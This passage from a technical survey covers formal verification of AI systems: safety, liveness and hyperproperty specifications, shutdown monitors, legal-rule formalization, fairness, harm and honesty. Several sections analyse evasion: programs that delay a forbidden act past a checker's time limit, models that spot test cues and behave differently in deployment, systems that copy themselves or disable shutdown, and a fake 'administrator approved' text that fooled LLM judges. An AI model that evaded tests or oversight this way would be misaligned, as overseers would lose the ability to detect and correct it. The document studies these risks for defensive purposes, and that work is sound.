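The results were very different for programs designed to defeat a checker. Pérez-Acle wrote one against each of eight checkers and tested each with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time limit was right at every limit, and the other seven were always wrong. In one of the paper's designs, a program simply counts down from *d* and does the forbidden thing at step 2*d* + 3, so with *d* = 1,000 it passes a test of 2,000 steps.

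Pérez-Acle cautions that the random programs do not show how deployed AI agents behave. Random instructions seldom produce a long delay, but a programmer can add one with a line or two of code. Passing a test is therefore much better evidence about a program whose author had no reason to evade the test.

### What a deadline changes

If the company replaces "eventually" with "within 60 seconds", its liveness property becomes a safety property. A request that has waited for 61 seconds is a violation, and no later answer can undo it. Engineers can now use the invariant that no unanswered request is more than 60 seconds old. Suppose the system spends at most 3 seconds on each request and turns new ones away once 20 are waiting or in progress. Then even the last of the 20 is answered within 60 seconds.

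The deadline implies the original claim but is stricter. If the first request takes one minute, the second two minutes, and so on, every request eventually gets an answer, yet no fixed deadline holds. Proving the deadline also takes more assumptions. Besides assuming that the system keeps working through its queue, which was enough to prove "eventually", engineers need limits on how long each request takes and how many can wait. A slow network can break the limit on request time. Somebody also has to choose the deadline, and an answer after 61 seconds counts as a failure even if the customer does not mind.

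A timer that sends messages can enforce a deadline in seconds, which halting cannot do. It could reply "we are looking into this" to every request after 59 seconds. That satisfies the claim only if the reply counts as an answer, and a claim about time alone does not define what counts. Pérez-Acle's version of the requirement accepts any valid answer, whatever its quality.

### Claims A and D

Claim A, that a payments assistant never sends money to an unapproved account, is a safety property. It also meets the narrower condition of Basin and colleagues, because every violation requires a payment, which the software can refuse. The gate cannot control the list of approved accounts, but it can observe changes to it. It can therefore enforce "pay only accounts that are on the list at the time", but not "pay only accounts that the finance department will never have to remove", because that depends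 on the future.

An assistant that pays nobody also satisfies claim A. If the company wants its suppliers paid, it needs a second claim, such as "the assistant pays every approved invoice within 30 days." This is also a safety property, but no gate can enforce it by refusing payments.

Claim D, that a system lets people shut it down, could mean that the system eventually stops after a shutdown command. This is a liveness property, and a poor choice, because a system that keeps delaying its shutdown never visibly violates it. A better version is that the system takes no action more than five seconds after the command. A monitor can enforce this despite the time limit, because only an action by the system can violate it, and the monitor can block that action. The rule has the same form as the ban on logins after a failure and Ray's ban on sending anything after revocation.

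People may also mean that the system never prevents anyone from giving the shutdown command. This is a safety property if "prevents" refers to particular events, such as changes to the software that receives the command. The property is much harder to state if "prevents" also covers persuading the operators that a shutdown is unnecessary.

Enforcing the five-second rule depends on two of Schneider's assumptions, that the monitor can stop the system and that the system cannot tamper with the monitor. Claim A treats these as background conditions for engineers to arrange, but whether they hold is most of what people wanted to know from claim D. If the system can copy itself to another computer or disable the process that receives the command, the proof about the monitor no longer applies. Engineers would have to rule this out separately, for example by isolating the system from other computers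 and fitting a power switch that no software can override.

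## Decide whether runs must be compared with one another

A payment gate checks each run separately, which is enough for claim A. Other guarantees depend on what the system would have done in a different run. Suppose an assistant negotiates with suppliers and has to keep the company's maximum price secret. It offers one supplier 4,500 euros. If it opens every negotiation at 4,500 euros, the offer reveals nothing, but if it always opens at 90 percent of the maximum, the supplier can work out that the maximum is 5,000. The message is the same in both cases, so nobody can find the leak by reading it.

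Equal treatment raises the same problem, because a refused loan shows discrimination only if the bank would have approved an otherwise identical applicant. Claim B, that a model behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it, is a comparison between runs by definition.

### Properties of sets of runs

Each property in the previous section was a set of traces, and a system had the property if all its traces were in the set. Claim B cannot take this form. A model that approves every request and a model that rejects every request both meet claim B, so a set of acceptable traces would have to contain all the traces of both. A third model, which approves every request in tests and rejects every request in use, violates claim B. But each of its traces is also a trace of one of the first two models, so the set would contain them all and the third model would wrongly count as meeting the claim.

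*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) solves this by defining a *hyperproperty* as a set of sets of traces. Each member is the full set of traces of one acceptable system, so a system with trace set *T* satisfies hyperproperty **H** exactly when *T* ∈ **H**. The paper's main example is *noninterference*, which requires that commands from users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe on the same computer.

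They extend the concepts of safety and liveness in the same way:

- In a *safety hyperproperty*, every violation shows in a finite set of finite traces, and neither longer runs nor additional runs can repair it. If *k* traces are always enough to show a violation, the hyperproperty is *k-safety*.
- In a *liveness hyperproperty*, every finite set of finite traces could still belong to a system that complies.

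For a system without random outputs, claim B is 2-safety, because two runs that give different answers to the same request prove a violation. Some claims need more runs. Suppose a system stores a password in five pieces and must never reveal all five across its runs. If each run reveals a different piece, it takes five runs to show the violation. The requirement that response time average less than one second over all runs is a liveness hyperproperty, because enough fast runs can bring the average down after any finite number of slow ones.

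### Running copies side by side

*Self-composition* lets engineers check a comparison with tools made for single runs. They combine two copies of a program, give each copy its own variables, and state the claim about the combined program. Here are two copies of a program that opens at 4,500 euros but never offers more than the maximum:

```
offer1 = 4500
if maximum1 < offer1:
    offer1 = maximum1

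offer2 = 4500
if maximum2 < offer2:
    offer2 = maximum2
```

The secret is safe if `offer1` always equals `offer2` when the combined program ends, whatever the two maximums are. This is an ordinary safety property of that program, and a verifier would find that it fails. With maximums of 4,000 and 5,000, the offers are 4,000 and 4,500. Tests that used only maximums above 4,500 would miss the leak.

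Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method works for every *k*-safety hyperproperty. The original system has the hyperproperty exactly when *k* copies of it, running side by side, have a corresponding ordinary safety property. Engineers can then look for an invariant, as they did for the expenses program. Engineers have no such complete method for liveness hyperproperties, or for safety hyperproperties with no fixed limit on how many runs it takes to show a violation.

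The number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of copies, because *k* copies of a system with *n* states can have *n*<sup>*k*</sup> combinations of states. In the expenses program, the 101 values of `paid` become 10,201 pairs with two copies and more than a million triples with three. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLU units, so the number of on-off patterns rises from 2<sup>300</sup> to 2<sup>600</sup>. In practice the copies often share most of their input, which rules out many combinations.

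### For every run, there is another run

*A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) introduces HyperLTL, a language for writing such claims. It adds two quantifiers to a standard logic of time. A means "for all runs" and E means "there is a run". The rule for the negotiating assistant begins with AA because it applies to every two runs. If the supplier sees the same thing at the start of both runs, the supplier must see the same thing throughout both.

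The AA rule forbids any visible randomness, even if it has nothing to do with the secret. A more permissive rule, which begins with AE, requires that for every run there is another run that contains no secret data and looks the same to the supplier, so whatever the supplier sees could have happened without the secret.

Mixing the quantifiers makes checking harder. Two runs are enough to refute an AA rule. To refute an AE rule, someone has to show that a run has no partner, which requires an argument about all the other runs. For systems with finitely many states, Koleini and colleagues do this in four steps:

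1. Put two copies of the system side by side and keep only the pairs of runs that match.
2. Delete the second run from each pair, which leaves the runs that have a partner.
3. Take the complement, which contains every sequence that has no partner.
4. Check whether any run of the system is in that complement. If none is, the rule holds.

The third step can make the description of the runs exponentially larger. An AA rule needs neither the deletion nor the complement, because the verifier can search directly for a pair of runs that breaks the rule. The algorithm handles rules with one switch between A and E, and its designers knew of no security rule that needed more than one.

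AE rules also offer less protection than they seem to. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that randomly chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a rule that the secret must not affect which outputs are possible. If an engineer removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret and breaks the rule. Although removing behaviour can never break a safety hyperproperty, it can break an AE rule because the rule requires certain runs to exist.

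The rule would also allow the original system to output the secret 98 percent of the time. Such rules barely constrain language models, because these models can in principle write any text, with or without the secret, so a matching run always exists.

### Leaks through silence

The two copies of the negotiation program always finish, which makes their offers easy to compare. Pérez-Acle studies programs that may run forever. Each program receives a secret bit and can publish a series of values. A program *p* is confidential if Out(*p*, 0) = Out(*p*, 1), where Out(*p*, *h*) is everything *p* ever publishes when the secret is *h*, ignoring timing.

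As with the requirement to answer every request, no procedure can confirm every program that complies, and none can confirm every program that doesn't. For example, a program might publish 0 and stop if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first simulates another computation and publishes 0 only when that computation finishes. If the computation never finishes, the program leaks the secret by publishing nothing, but at any given moment the 0 might still arrive.

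A weaker rule requires only that two runs never publish different values at the same position. If the fifth value is 7 in one run and 8 in the other, two finite logs are enough to prove the violation. The rule is therefore 2-safety, but it still allows a run to leak information by going silent. Clarkson and Schneider found the same division in noninterference. For the systems they consider, it is a safety hyperproperty if whether a program finishes is disregarded, but neither safety nor liveness if finishing counts as information.

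A deadline lets a test detect silence by counting "nothing yet" as an output, but the test can then reject a program whose runs differ only in speed. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with random programs, a test that compared everything published by the deadline wrongly rejected up to 0.37 percent of the compliant programs of a given length. Longer deadlines did not help. With a deadline of 4,096 steps, the test wrongly rejected 5,434 programs, each of which published the same endless series at different speeds in its two runs. It made no mistakes on the 305,340 compliant programs whose runs both finished in time.

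Claim B needs a deadline for the same reason. An agent might complete a task in tests but put it off forever in use, and without a deadline nobody could prove from its logs that it behaved differently.

### Comparing copies of a neural network

Most verifiers for neural networks take one network, a range for each input and a condition such as "the output is at least 0". *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) shows how to express comparisons between runs in this form. The method adds two small auxiliary networks, built by hand rather than trained. One generates the inputs to compare and sends each to its own copy of the main network. The other takes all the inputs and outputs and returns a number that is at least 0 exactly when they satisfy the claim. The combination is a single larger network, so existing tools can check it. Global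 robustness and several other claims about all inputs fit this form.

The payments network from earlier scores a request from the size of the payment and how well the company knows the supplier. The company might want a guarantee that, for payments of the same size, a better-known supplier never gets a lower score. The input network takes a payment size *s* and two familiarity ratings, *a* and *b*. It sends (*s*, min(*a*, *b*)) to one copy and (*s*, max(*a*, *b*)) to the other. ReLU units can do this exactly, since max(*a*, *b*) = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + *b*. The output network subtracts the score for the lower rating from the score for the higher one.

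The claim is true, because raising the familiarity rating by *t* raises *h*<sub>1</sub> by *t* and cannot raise *h*<sub>2</sub>. But interval bounds do not prove it, because they leave out how the scores are related. They place each score between −20 and 20, which shows only that the difference is at least −40. A useful verifier has to track how the copies are related, and Boetius and Leue accept that specialised methods are still necessary.

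Their formula for this kind of claim mistakenly omits the requirement that the remaining inputs be the same in both copies. A network can therefore satisfy it only if the output does not depend on any of those inputs. A verifier that checks the formula correctly would reject networks that satisfy the intended claim.

The method also covers *individual fairness*, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. One way to formalise it is ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *K*‖*x* − *x*′‖, where *x* and *x*′ describe two people and *K* limits how fast the result can change. Somebody first has to decide how to measure the distance between people. *Dependency fairness* avoids most of this problem by comparing only people who are identical except for one sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity. If the attribute has four possible values, the input network makes four versions of each applicant,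 and the output network checks that all four get the same decision. (Group fairness, which compares rates across groups, is a matter for the next section.)

Boetius and Leue consider dependency fairness too simple for real use, because a network that never receives the attribute passes automatically. Such a network could still discriminate by using a postcode that reveals an applicant's likely ethnicity.

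They contributed a way to write specifications but did not verify any networks with it. They cite other researchers' work on fairness in 2020 and global robustness in 2022 as evidence that such proofs are feasible. The later study by Athavale and colleagues also compared two copies of a network, but only for very small networks.

### Claim B as a formula

Claim B has the same form as dependency fairness, with a sign that someone is testing the model in place of the sensitive attribute. Let *x* be the task, *z* a *test cue* and *f*(*x*, *z*) what the model does. The specification is:

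*f*(*x*, *z*) = *f*(*x*, *z*′) for every task *x* and all test cues *z* and *z*′

Suppose a small model receives ten bits that describe a task and one bit that is 1 during tests. There are 1,024 possible tasks, so a computer can check them all:

```
for each of the 1,024 tasks x:
    if f(x, 0) differs from f(x, 1):
        report x
```

If the program reports nothing, it has proved claim B for this model. The check takes 2,048 runs, two for each task. If the model behaved differently on only one task, checking only a random sample of 100 tasks would miss it 90 percent of the time.

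More cues make the check longer, but each answer only needs to be compared with the answer for the first cue. If they all match it, all the answers are equal. With 20 cue bits there would be about a billion runs, which is still possible for a small model.

The specification is also easy to enforce. Software in front of the model can set the cue bit to 0 every time, so the model cannot respond to it. As with a withheld sensitive attribute, this works only if the information appears nowhere else in the input.

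### Cues that are part of the task

Suppose the tenth task bit shows whether an invoice is for a round amount. Test writers tend to choose round amounts, while real invoices rarely have them. A model that follows the rules for round amounts and breaks them otherwise would behave well in the tests and badly in use. It would still pass the exhaustive check, because both runs in each pair have the same amount.

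Engineers could treat the tenth bit as another cue and require the model to behave the same way whether or not the amount is round. But an accountant may have good reason to examine round amounts more carefully, since people who forge invoices sometimes choose them. The bit is then both a test cue and part of the task. Forbidding any response to it would rule out sensible caution along with the model's trick, but a specification that ignores the bit would miss the trick.

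Language models make this much harder because a prompt has no separate field for cues. A fictional company name, an unusually neat set of files or an overly tempting request could each be a cue that the model is being tested. To apply the formula, engineers need a procedure *g*(*x*, *z*) that writes a task *x* and a cue *z* into one prompt. A proof covers only the prompts that *g* can produce.

A better formula cannot remove this choice. A model can respond to a test only through its input. If a test and a real request give a model without randomness exactly the same input and internal state, it must do the same thing in both, and claim B holds trivially. The claim is informative only when the inputs differ, and people must then decide which differences should not matter. That judgement depends on what the inputs mean.

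### When outputs are random

Two runs of a language model can differ just because it picks its tokens at random, so the specification has to compare probabilities. Let *P*<sub>*x*,*z*</sub>(*S*) be the probability that the model's output is in the set *S*, given task *x* and cue *z*. The new requirement is:

|*P*<sub>*x*,*z*</sub>(*S*) − *P*<sub>*x*,*z*′</sub>(*S*)| ≤ ε for every *x*, *z*, *z*′ and *S*

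The largest such difference over all sets *S* is the *total variation distance* between the two output distributions. Clarkson and Schneider's version of noninterference for random systems requires equal probabilities, which corresponds to ε = 0. This requirement is too strict for most language models, since almost any change to a prompt shifts the probabilities slightly.

The bound lets people apply test results to real use. If the model takes a harmful action on a task with probability *p* during a test, the probability on the same task in use is at most *p* + ε. But ε has to be small compared with the risk. With *p* = 10<sup>−4</sup> and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.0101, about a hundred times the rate in the test. For rare harms, limiting the ratio of the probabilities is better. If no output becomes more than 1.1 times as likely when the cue changes, the limit for the same *p* is 1.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup>.

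Estimating small differences from separate samples takes many samples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a model approves a payment 51 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, a tester needs about 39,000 answers for each cue. Engineers who control the model's random numbers can test more efficiently by running two copies with the same random numbers and different cues, and counting how often the outputs differ. The total variation distance cannot exceed the probability that the outputs of a pair differ. If none of 10,000 pairs differ, the distance for that task and those two cues is below 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> with 95 percent confidence.

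The paired method can give a bound that is much too high for long answers, because a slight shift in probability may change one word, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Comparing only the actions, such as the payment orders, avoids counting harmless differences in wording.

### Copying, resetting and replaying a model

Ordinary logs seldom contain two runs with the same task and different cues. Clarkson and Schneider therefore imagine an observer who can reset the system at any time and start another run. An auditor with a copy of an AI model can restore the same starting state as often as necessary and change one thing in the input, whereas a human employee would remember the earlier interview. The reset must also restore the agent's saved notes, files and clock, or the comparison will mix their effects with the effect of the cue.

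*Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2024) builds monitors that watch a fixed number of runs at once. If a rule can be written in the paper's logic without an "eventually" condition, the monitor raises an alarm when, and only when, the runs it watches break that rule. Its verdict applies only to those runs. A company could use a similar method while the system operates, by running a second copy with a different cue and holding back any payment on which the copies disagree.

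An auditor who replays recorded requests does not need to list the cues. If the auditor restores the model's state, random numbers and complete input, nothing available to the model differs from the original run. The replay shows what the model does on that request, and the auditor can examine the run more closely than anyone could at the time. It does not show what the model does on unrecorded requests, and a modified prompt may contain new cues that let the model recognise the test.

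Agents are harder to replay because their actions affect what they see next. If the copy sends a different email from the original, the log contains no reply to it. The auditor then has to invent a reply, and anything unrealistic in it can be a test cue.

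## Turn vague and value-laden norms into checkable conditions

Account numbers and clock times are easy to put into a formula, but many rules use words such as "safe", "fair" or "harmful", which somebody must define before a verifier can check them. In the standard example, from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), a rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart calls the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He writes that "logic is silent on how to classify particulars", so somebody has to decide the doubtful cases.

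### Vagueness, open texture and disagreement

A word is *vague* if nobody can tell where on a known scale it stops applying. If a park bans "heavy" vehicles, people may argue about one that weighs 900 kilograms. Setting a precise limit, such as 1,000 kilograms, removes the vagueness.

Ordinary concepts have *open texture*, meaning that new cases can arise that their existing definitions do not settle. Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in his 1945 paper "Verifiability", which Shapiro and Roberts (2019) quote in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. Waismann asks what we would say about a substance that passed every test for gold but also emitted a new kind of radiation. He concludes, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." For instance, adding a weight limit to a rule against vehicles in the park does not settle whether a delivery drone hovering above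 the grass is in the park. Shapiro and Roberts note that many philosophers exempt words like "gold" because they expect science to settle the new cases. This exemption doesn't help with the park rule, since no experiment can show whether a drone should count as a vehicle.

A formal specification always gives an answer. If "vehicle" means "has wheels and an engine", the wheel-less drone may enter, though nobody decided that it should. Engineers can at least make a specification err towards refusal by listing what is permitted and refusing everything else. If the payments assistant of claim A authorises an unapproved company to withdraw money by direct debit, people could argue about whether the assistant "sent" the money. A gate that permits only transfers to approved accounts blocks the direct debit even if its designers never thought of that method, but it also blocks harmless new ways of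 paying.

People can also disagree about values. Schauer (2008) discusses Lon Fuller's reply to Hart, in which a truck in perfect working order is to stand in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought whether the rule excludes it depends on the rule's purpose. Two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about the truck if one wants the park to be safe and the other wants it free of machines. A more precise rule would make the disagreement explicit, but somebody with authority would have to settle it.

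### From a traffic rule to a formula

Researchers have tried to formalise traffic law for self-driving cars for more than a decade. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues worked from the German traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) summarise their method as extracting the rules, making them concrete, defining the terms and writing the formulas. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first wrote rules with undefined terms such as "safe distance", then defined each term using position, speed and acceleration. A theorem prover checked the definitions and generated code for monitoring a vehicle.

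Take the German rule that drivers must, as a rule, keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly. Engineers can turn it into a checkable condition in four steps:

1. *List the terms.* "The vehicle ahead", "far enough", "brakes suddenly" and "as a rule" all need definitions.
2. *Replace each with a measurable condition.* The car from the braking example reacts in half a second and slows by 8 metres per second every second. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes equally hard. If the car travels at *v* metres per second and the vehicle ahead at *u*, which is no faster, the car needs a gap of *d* = 0.5*v* + *v*<sup>2</sup>/16 − *u*<sup>2</sup>/16. At 20 metres per second, it needs 10 metres behind a vehicle at the same speed and 26 metres behind one travelling at 12.
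3. *Test the result on hard cases.* If another driver cuts in 5 metres ahead, the car breaks the rule at once through no fault of its own. The rule's writers could give it three seconds to restore the gap.
4. *Record each decision and who made it.*

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With G for "at every moment" and H<sub>[0,3]</sub> for "throughout the last three seconds", the rule becomes:

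G(H<sub>[0,3]</sub> ahead(*x*) → gap(*x*) ≥ *d*)

This is a safety property in the formal sense, so a monitor can detect every violation. But it no longer requires a safe gap during the three seconds after another vehicle cuts in. The record of decisions might look like this:

| Words in the law | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| "The vehicle ahead" | The nearest vehicle that overlaps the car's lane | Engineers, with advice from lawyers |
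| "Brakes suddenly" | Slows by 8 metres per second every second | The vehicle regulator, from brake tests |
| "As a rule" | Three seconds to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in | Legislators or a court |

Brake tests can show that the figure of 8 is wrong. The three seconds are partly a choice about how much risk other road users should bear, so engineers should not make that choice alone.

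*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive formalised set of traffic rules. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff have since formalised Germany's existing intersection rules, which they found too ambiguous to apply directly. Researchers are still proposing new ways to write such rules, as in *MakSafe* (2026).

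### Exceptions that nobody listed

In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken finds most Dutch traffic law, including many exceptions, precise enough to express in logic. Drivers must keep right, for example, but not in a motorway traffic jam, and a police officer's instructions override both rules. A program can convert these priorities into explicit exceptions, so that the first rule becomes "if driving on a public road and no exception applies, keep right."

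Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act is harder to formalise. It forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic, and Prakken treats it as an implicit exception to all the more specific rules. Nobody can list in advance every situation in which following a rule would be dangerous. Logic can be used to apply an exception once someone has written it down, but not to work out that a new one is needed. Dutch law also has a general principle that permits some violations, such as driving safely through a red light when necessary to get an injured person to hospital.

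Prakken suggests that engineers do not need the full legal meaning of many open-textured terms. Government and industry could agree on a standard that is sufficient for compliance, even if it rules out some lawful driving. Such a standard would resemble a sound but incomplete verifier in this respect.

The approach works well when caution is always lawful, but Article 5 forbids impeding traffic as well as endangering it. Google once capped its cars at 25 miles per hour in 35-mile-per-hour zones for safety. Police in California stopped one that was driving at 24 with a long queue behind it, and Prakken thinks it would have violated Article 5 in the Netherlands. A standard for such a rule needs one limit on endangering traffic and another on impeding it, and engineers have to check that the car can always satisfy both.

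### Fairness conditions that conflict

Some conditions are individually clear but cannot all hold together. Individual fairness compares similar people, while *group fairness* compares rates across groups. Suppose a bank's model flags loan applicants who it predicts will default. The bank might want three figures to be the same for every group:

- *precision*, the share of flagged applicants who would default
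- the *miss rate*, the share of defaulters whom the model does not flag
- the *false-positive rate*, the share of reliable applicants whom the model flags.

Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that these figures are linked. If *p* is the *base rate*, the share of the group who would default, then:

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Take two groups of 1,000 applicants, with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both.

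| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 300 | 600 |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 480 |
| Flagged in total | 300 | 600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Would repay | 700 | 400 |
| False-positive rate | 8.6% | 30% |

A reliable applicant in the group with the higher base rate is 3.5 times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. A model that flags at least some defaulters in each group can equalise all three figures only if the base rates are equal or it never flags anyone wrongly. The bank can learn this from the formula before it builds anything. It then has to choose which inequality to accept, and people who agree on all the numbers may still choose differently.

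### Definitions of harm

Checking that a system causes no harm seems to require a definition of causing harm. In 2022, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proposed one that compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to them under a *default action*, such as giving no treatment. The harm is how much better the outcome would have been under the default, or zero if it would not have been better.

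Suppose half of the patients with some disease recover without treatment. A mild drug cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A strong drug cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both drugs lead to 80 percent survival, so a specification about survival rates cannot distinguish them. But the mild drug harms nobody. If the strong drug's deaths are unrelated to who would have recovered untreated, half of the patients it kills, or 10 percent of all patients, would have recovered without it.

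That last condition is hard to check. A clinical trial can show that 50 percent of patients survive without treatment and 80 percent with the strong drug, but nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Given only those two figures, the share of all patients who would die with the drug but survive without it could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. A proof about harm therefore needs a causal model of the patients, which becomes one of the proof's environment assumptions.

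Comparing an action with a default action can also give the wrong answer when there is a backup cause. Suppose a fraudulent program empties a customer's account, and another program would have emptied it an hour later. The customer would have lost the money even without the theft, so the comparison finds no harm. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, also in 2022, define harm using a theory of causation designed for such cases. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below a default level of wellbeing and an alternative would have led to a better one. Under this definition, the theft harms the customer. The default level also keeps the definition from counting every failure to give a gift as a harm.

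Both definitions require somebody to choose a default. For example, a benefits agency's AI system might stop a payment to someone who was never entitled to it. This harms the person if the default is their present income, but not if it is what the law entitles them to, and the mathematics works with either choice.

### Leaving a word to a judge

Engineers can also leave a difficult word undefined and let a person or a trained classifier apply it to each case, which makes the condition a *semantic predicate*. One of Ray's policies forbids an assistant to email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Ordinary code can check the list, but only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains personal data. The proof then shows that the gate never releases a message the judge has flagged to anyone outside the list. The proof is still correct if the judge misses some personal data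 and the message goes out.

A judge can miss a violation, or it can cause a *false block* by stopping something permitted. Most judges give each case a score, and lowering the score at which the gate blocks reduces misses but increases false blocks. Ray uses a standard result from statistics to show that, for a single decision and a given miss rate, there is a minimum false-block rate that no gate with the same information can beat.

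Ray had 23 judges score 97 instructions from ordinary tasks and 35 that were attackers' goals. Depending on the judge, a random attack scored higher than a random ordinary task 66 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With a limit of 10 percent missed attacks, Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent but blocked 78 percent of the ordinary tasks. With a limit of 5 percent, the gate had to block everything, whichever judge it used.

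The small sample explains part of this. Ray calibrated each gate on half of the attacks, 17 or 18 at a time, and the method adds one miss to the observed number as a precaution. One miss in 18 or 19 is more than 5 percent, so even a perfect judge would have failed to meet that target. More examples would allow a less cautious gate. The instructions also lacked the context that a judge would have in real use.

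Even a low miss rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. Attackers can also target the judge. When Ray added a short text claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

Ray also put two judges in front of a working agent and ran 949 episodes under each condition.

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
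|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller judge model prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The larger model's effect on attacks was not statistically significant. Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In a paired comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller model's gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. Engineers therefore cannot predict a gate's effect from the judge's error rates alone.

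Using a judge for as little as possible is often better. For example, a company could block all attachments to unapproved recipients and use the judge only to check the message text. The attachment rule would block some harmless files, but it would not depend on the judge.

### Translating written rules with language models

Experts take a long time to write formulas by hand, so researchers are trying to have language models do it, a task called *autoformalization*. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) reports that researchers still haven't agreed on how to formulate the task for first-order logic, a standard language for such formulas.

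Zin and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, could translate 20 legal rules into Prolog, a logic-based programming language. German courts have derived these rules from the solid white line on roads. With 19 worked examples in the prompt, the model translated 12 rules correctly, or 11 if the rules were first rewritten in a simplified English meant to be easier to formalise. It got 15 right with a prompt that made it identify who must do what, describe the traffic scene, map this to logic and then write the code. That is an error rate of 25 percent, but with only 20 rules the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 percent.

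Describing the scene helps because traffic rules leave so much unsaid, but it also leaves the model to fill in what the rule assumes. One rule forbids drivers to overtake in the oncoming lane on a road with a solid white line. The published translation applies only if both vehicles are in the same lane, a condition the rule does not contain. On a road with two lanes in each direction, the translation would not forbid a driver in the inner lane to cross the line to pass a wide truck in the outer lane. A reviewer could find this gap by testing hard cases, but checking the program's syntax would not reveal it.

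*Beyond Compilation* (2026) found the same weakness in translations of mathematics into Lean. It reviewed 145 translations that a faithfulness check had rejected and found real translation errors in 132. Many were plain mistakes, such as a statement that was true whatever the original theorem said. Such a statement is easy to prove, so a successful proof is no evidence that the translation is faithful. These figures cover only rejected translations, so they do not give an overall error rate. Mathematical statements are also usually much more precise than policies.

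*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) suggests having a language model draft formal properties from policy documents and having experts approve them. Drechsler and Plump want AI systems to use these properties both in training and when choosing actions. Each property has a priority, and a small program compares the possible actions from the highest priority down. At the first level where the numbers of violations differ, it selects the action with fewer. For example, if an attacker asks where someone is, the program selects lying because protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50, so nobody has to write an exception for lies that save lives. If two actions have the same number of violations at every level, the program reports that it cannot decide.

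The ordering handles some of the unlisted exceptions that worried Prakken, but it still requires information about which actions endanger life or manipulate someone. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that the guarantee depends on these classifications. They have demonstrated the comparison on small examples but have not trained a model with it.

Drechsler and Plump's ordering can also have consequences that are easy to overlook. They mark non-discrimination as a "hard" rule, so it outweighs every property not marked as hard, including the protection of life. If the only options are an action that discriminates but saves a life and one that avoids discrimination but lets the person die, the program selects the second. They offer the ordering only as an illustration, but an institution would need to test cases like this one before adopting it.

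## Test whether honesty can be specified without knowing what a system believes

People who disagree about the truck in the park can at least all see the truck. A lie is harder to identify, because it depends on what the speaker believes, and nobody can observe that directly. This matters for claim C, that an assistant does not deceive its user. People often use the word "honest" for three different requirements:

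- *Truthfulness*: what the system says is true.
- *Honesty*: the system believes what it says.
- *Non-deception*: the system does not intentionally give its hearer a false belief that it does not itself share.

Suppose the seller of a used car says it has no faults. If the seller has misread the mechanic's report and thinks the brakes are worn out when they are fine, the statement is true but dishonest. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a study of the logic of lying, discusses such accidental truths. If the seller instead relies on a mistaken report, the statement is honest but false. An actor who says on stage that he is the king of Denmark does not believe it, but he deceives nobody.

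A speaker can also deceive with a true statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, cites the American case Bronston v. United States. An examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had one himself.

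The table shows what someone has to find out to check each requirement.

| Requirement | The facts | The speaker's belief | The speaker's intention | The hearer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Yes | No | No | No |
| Honesty | No | Yes | No | No |
| Non-deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Systems that never make a false claim

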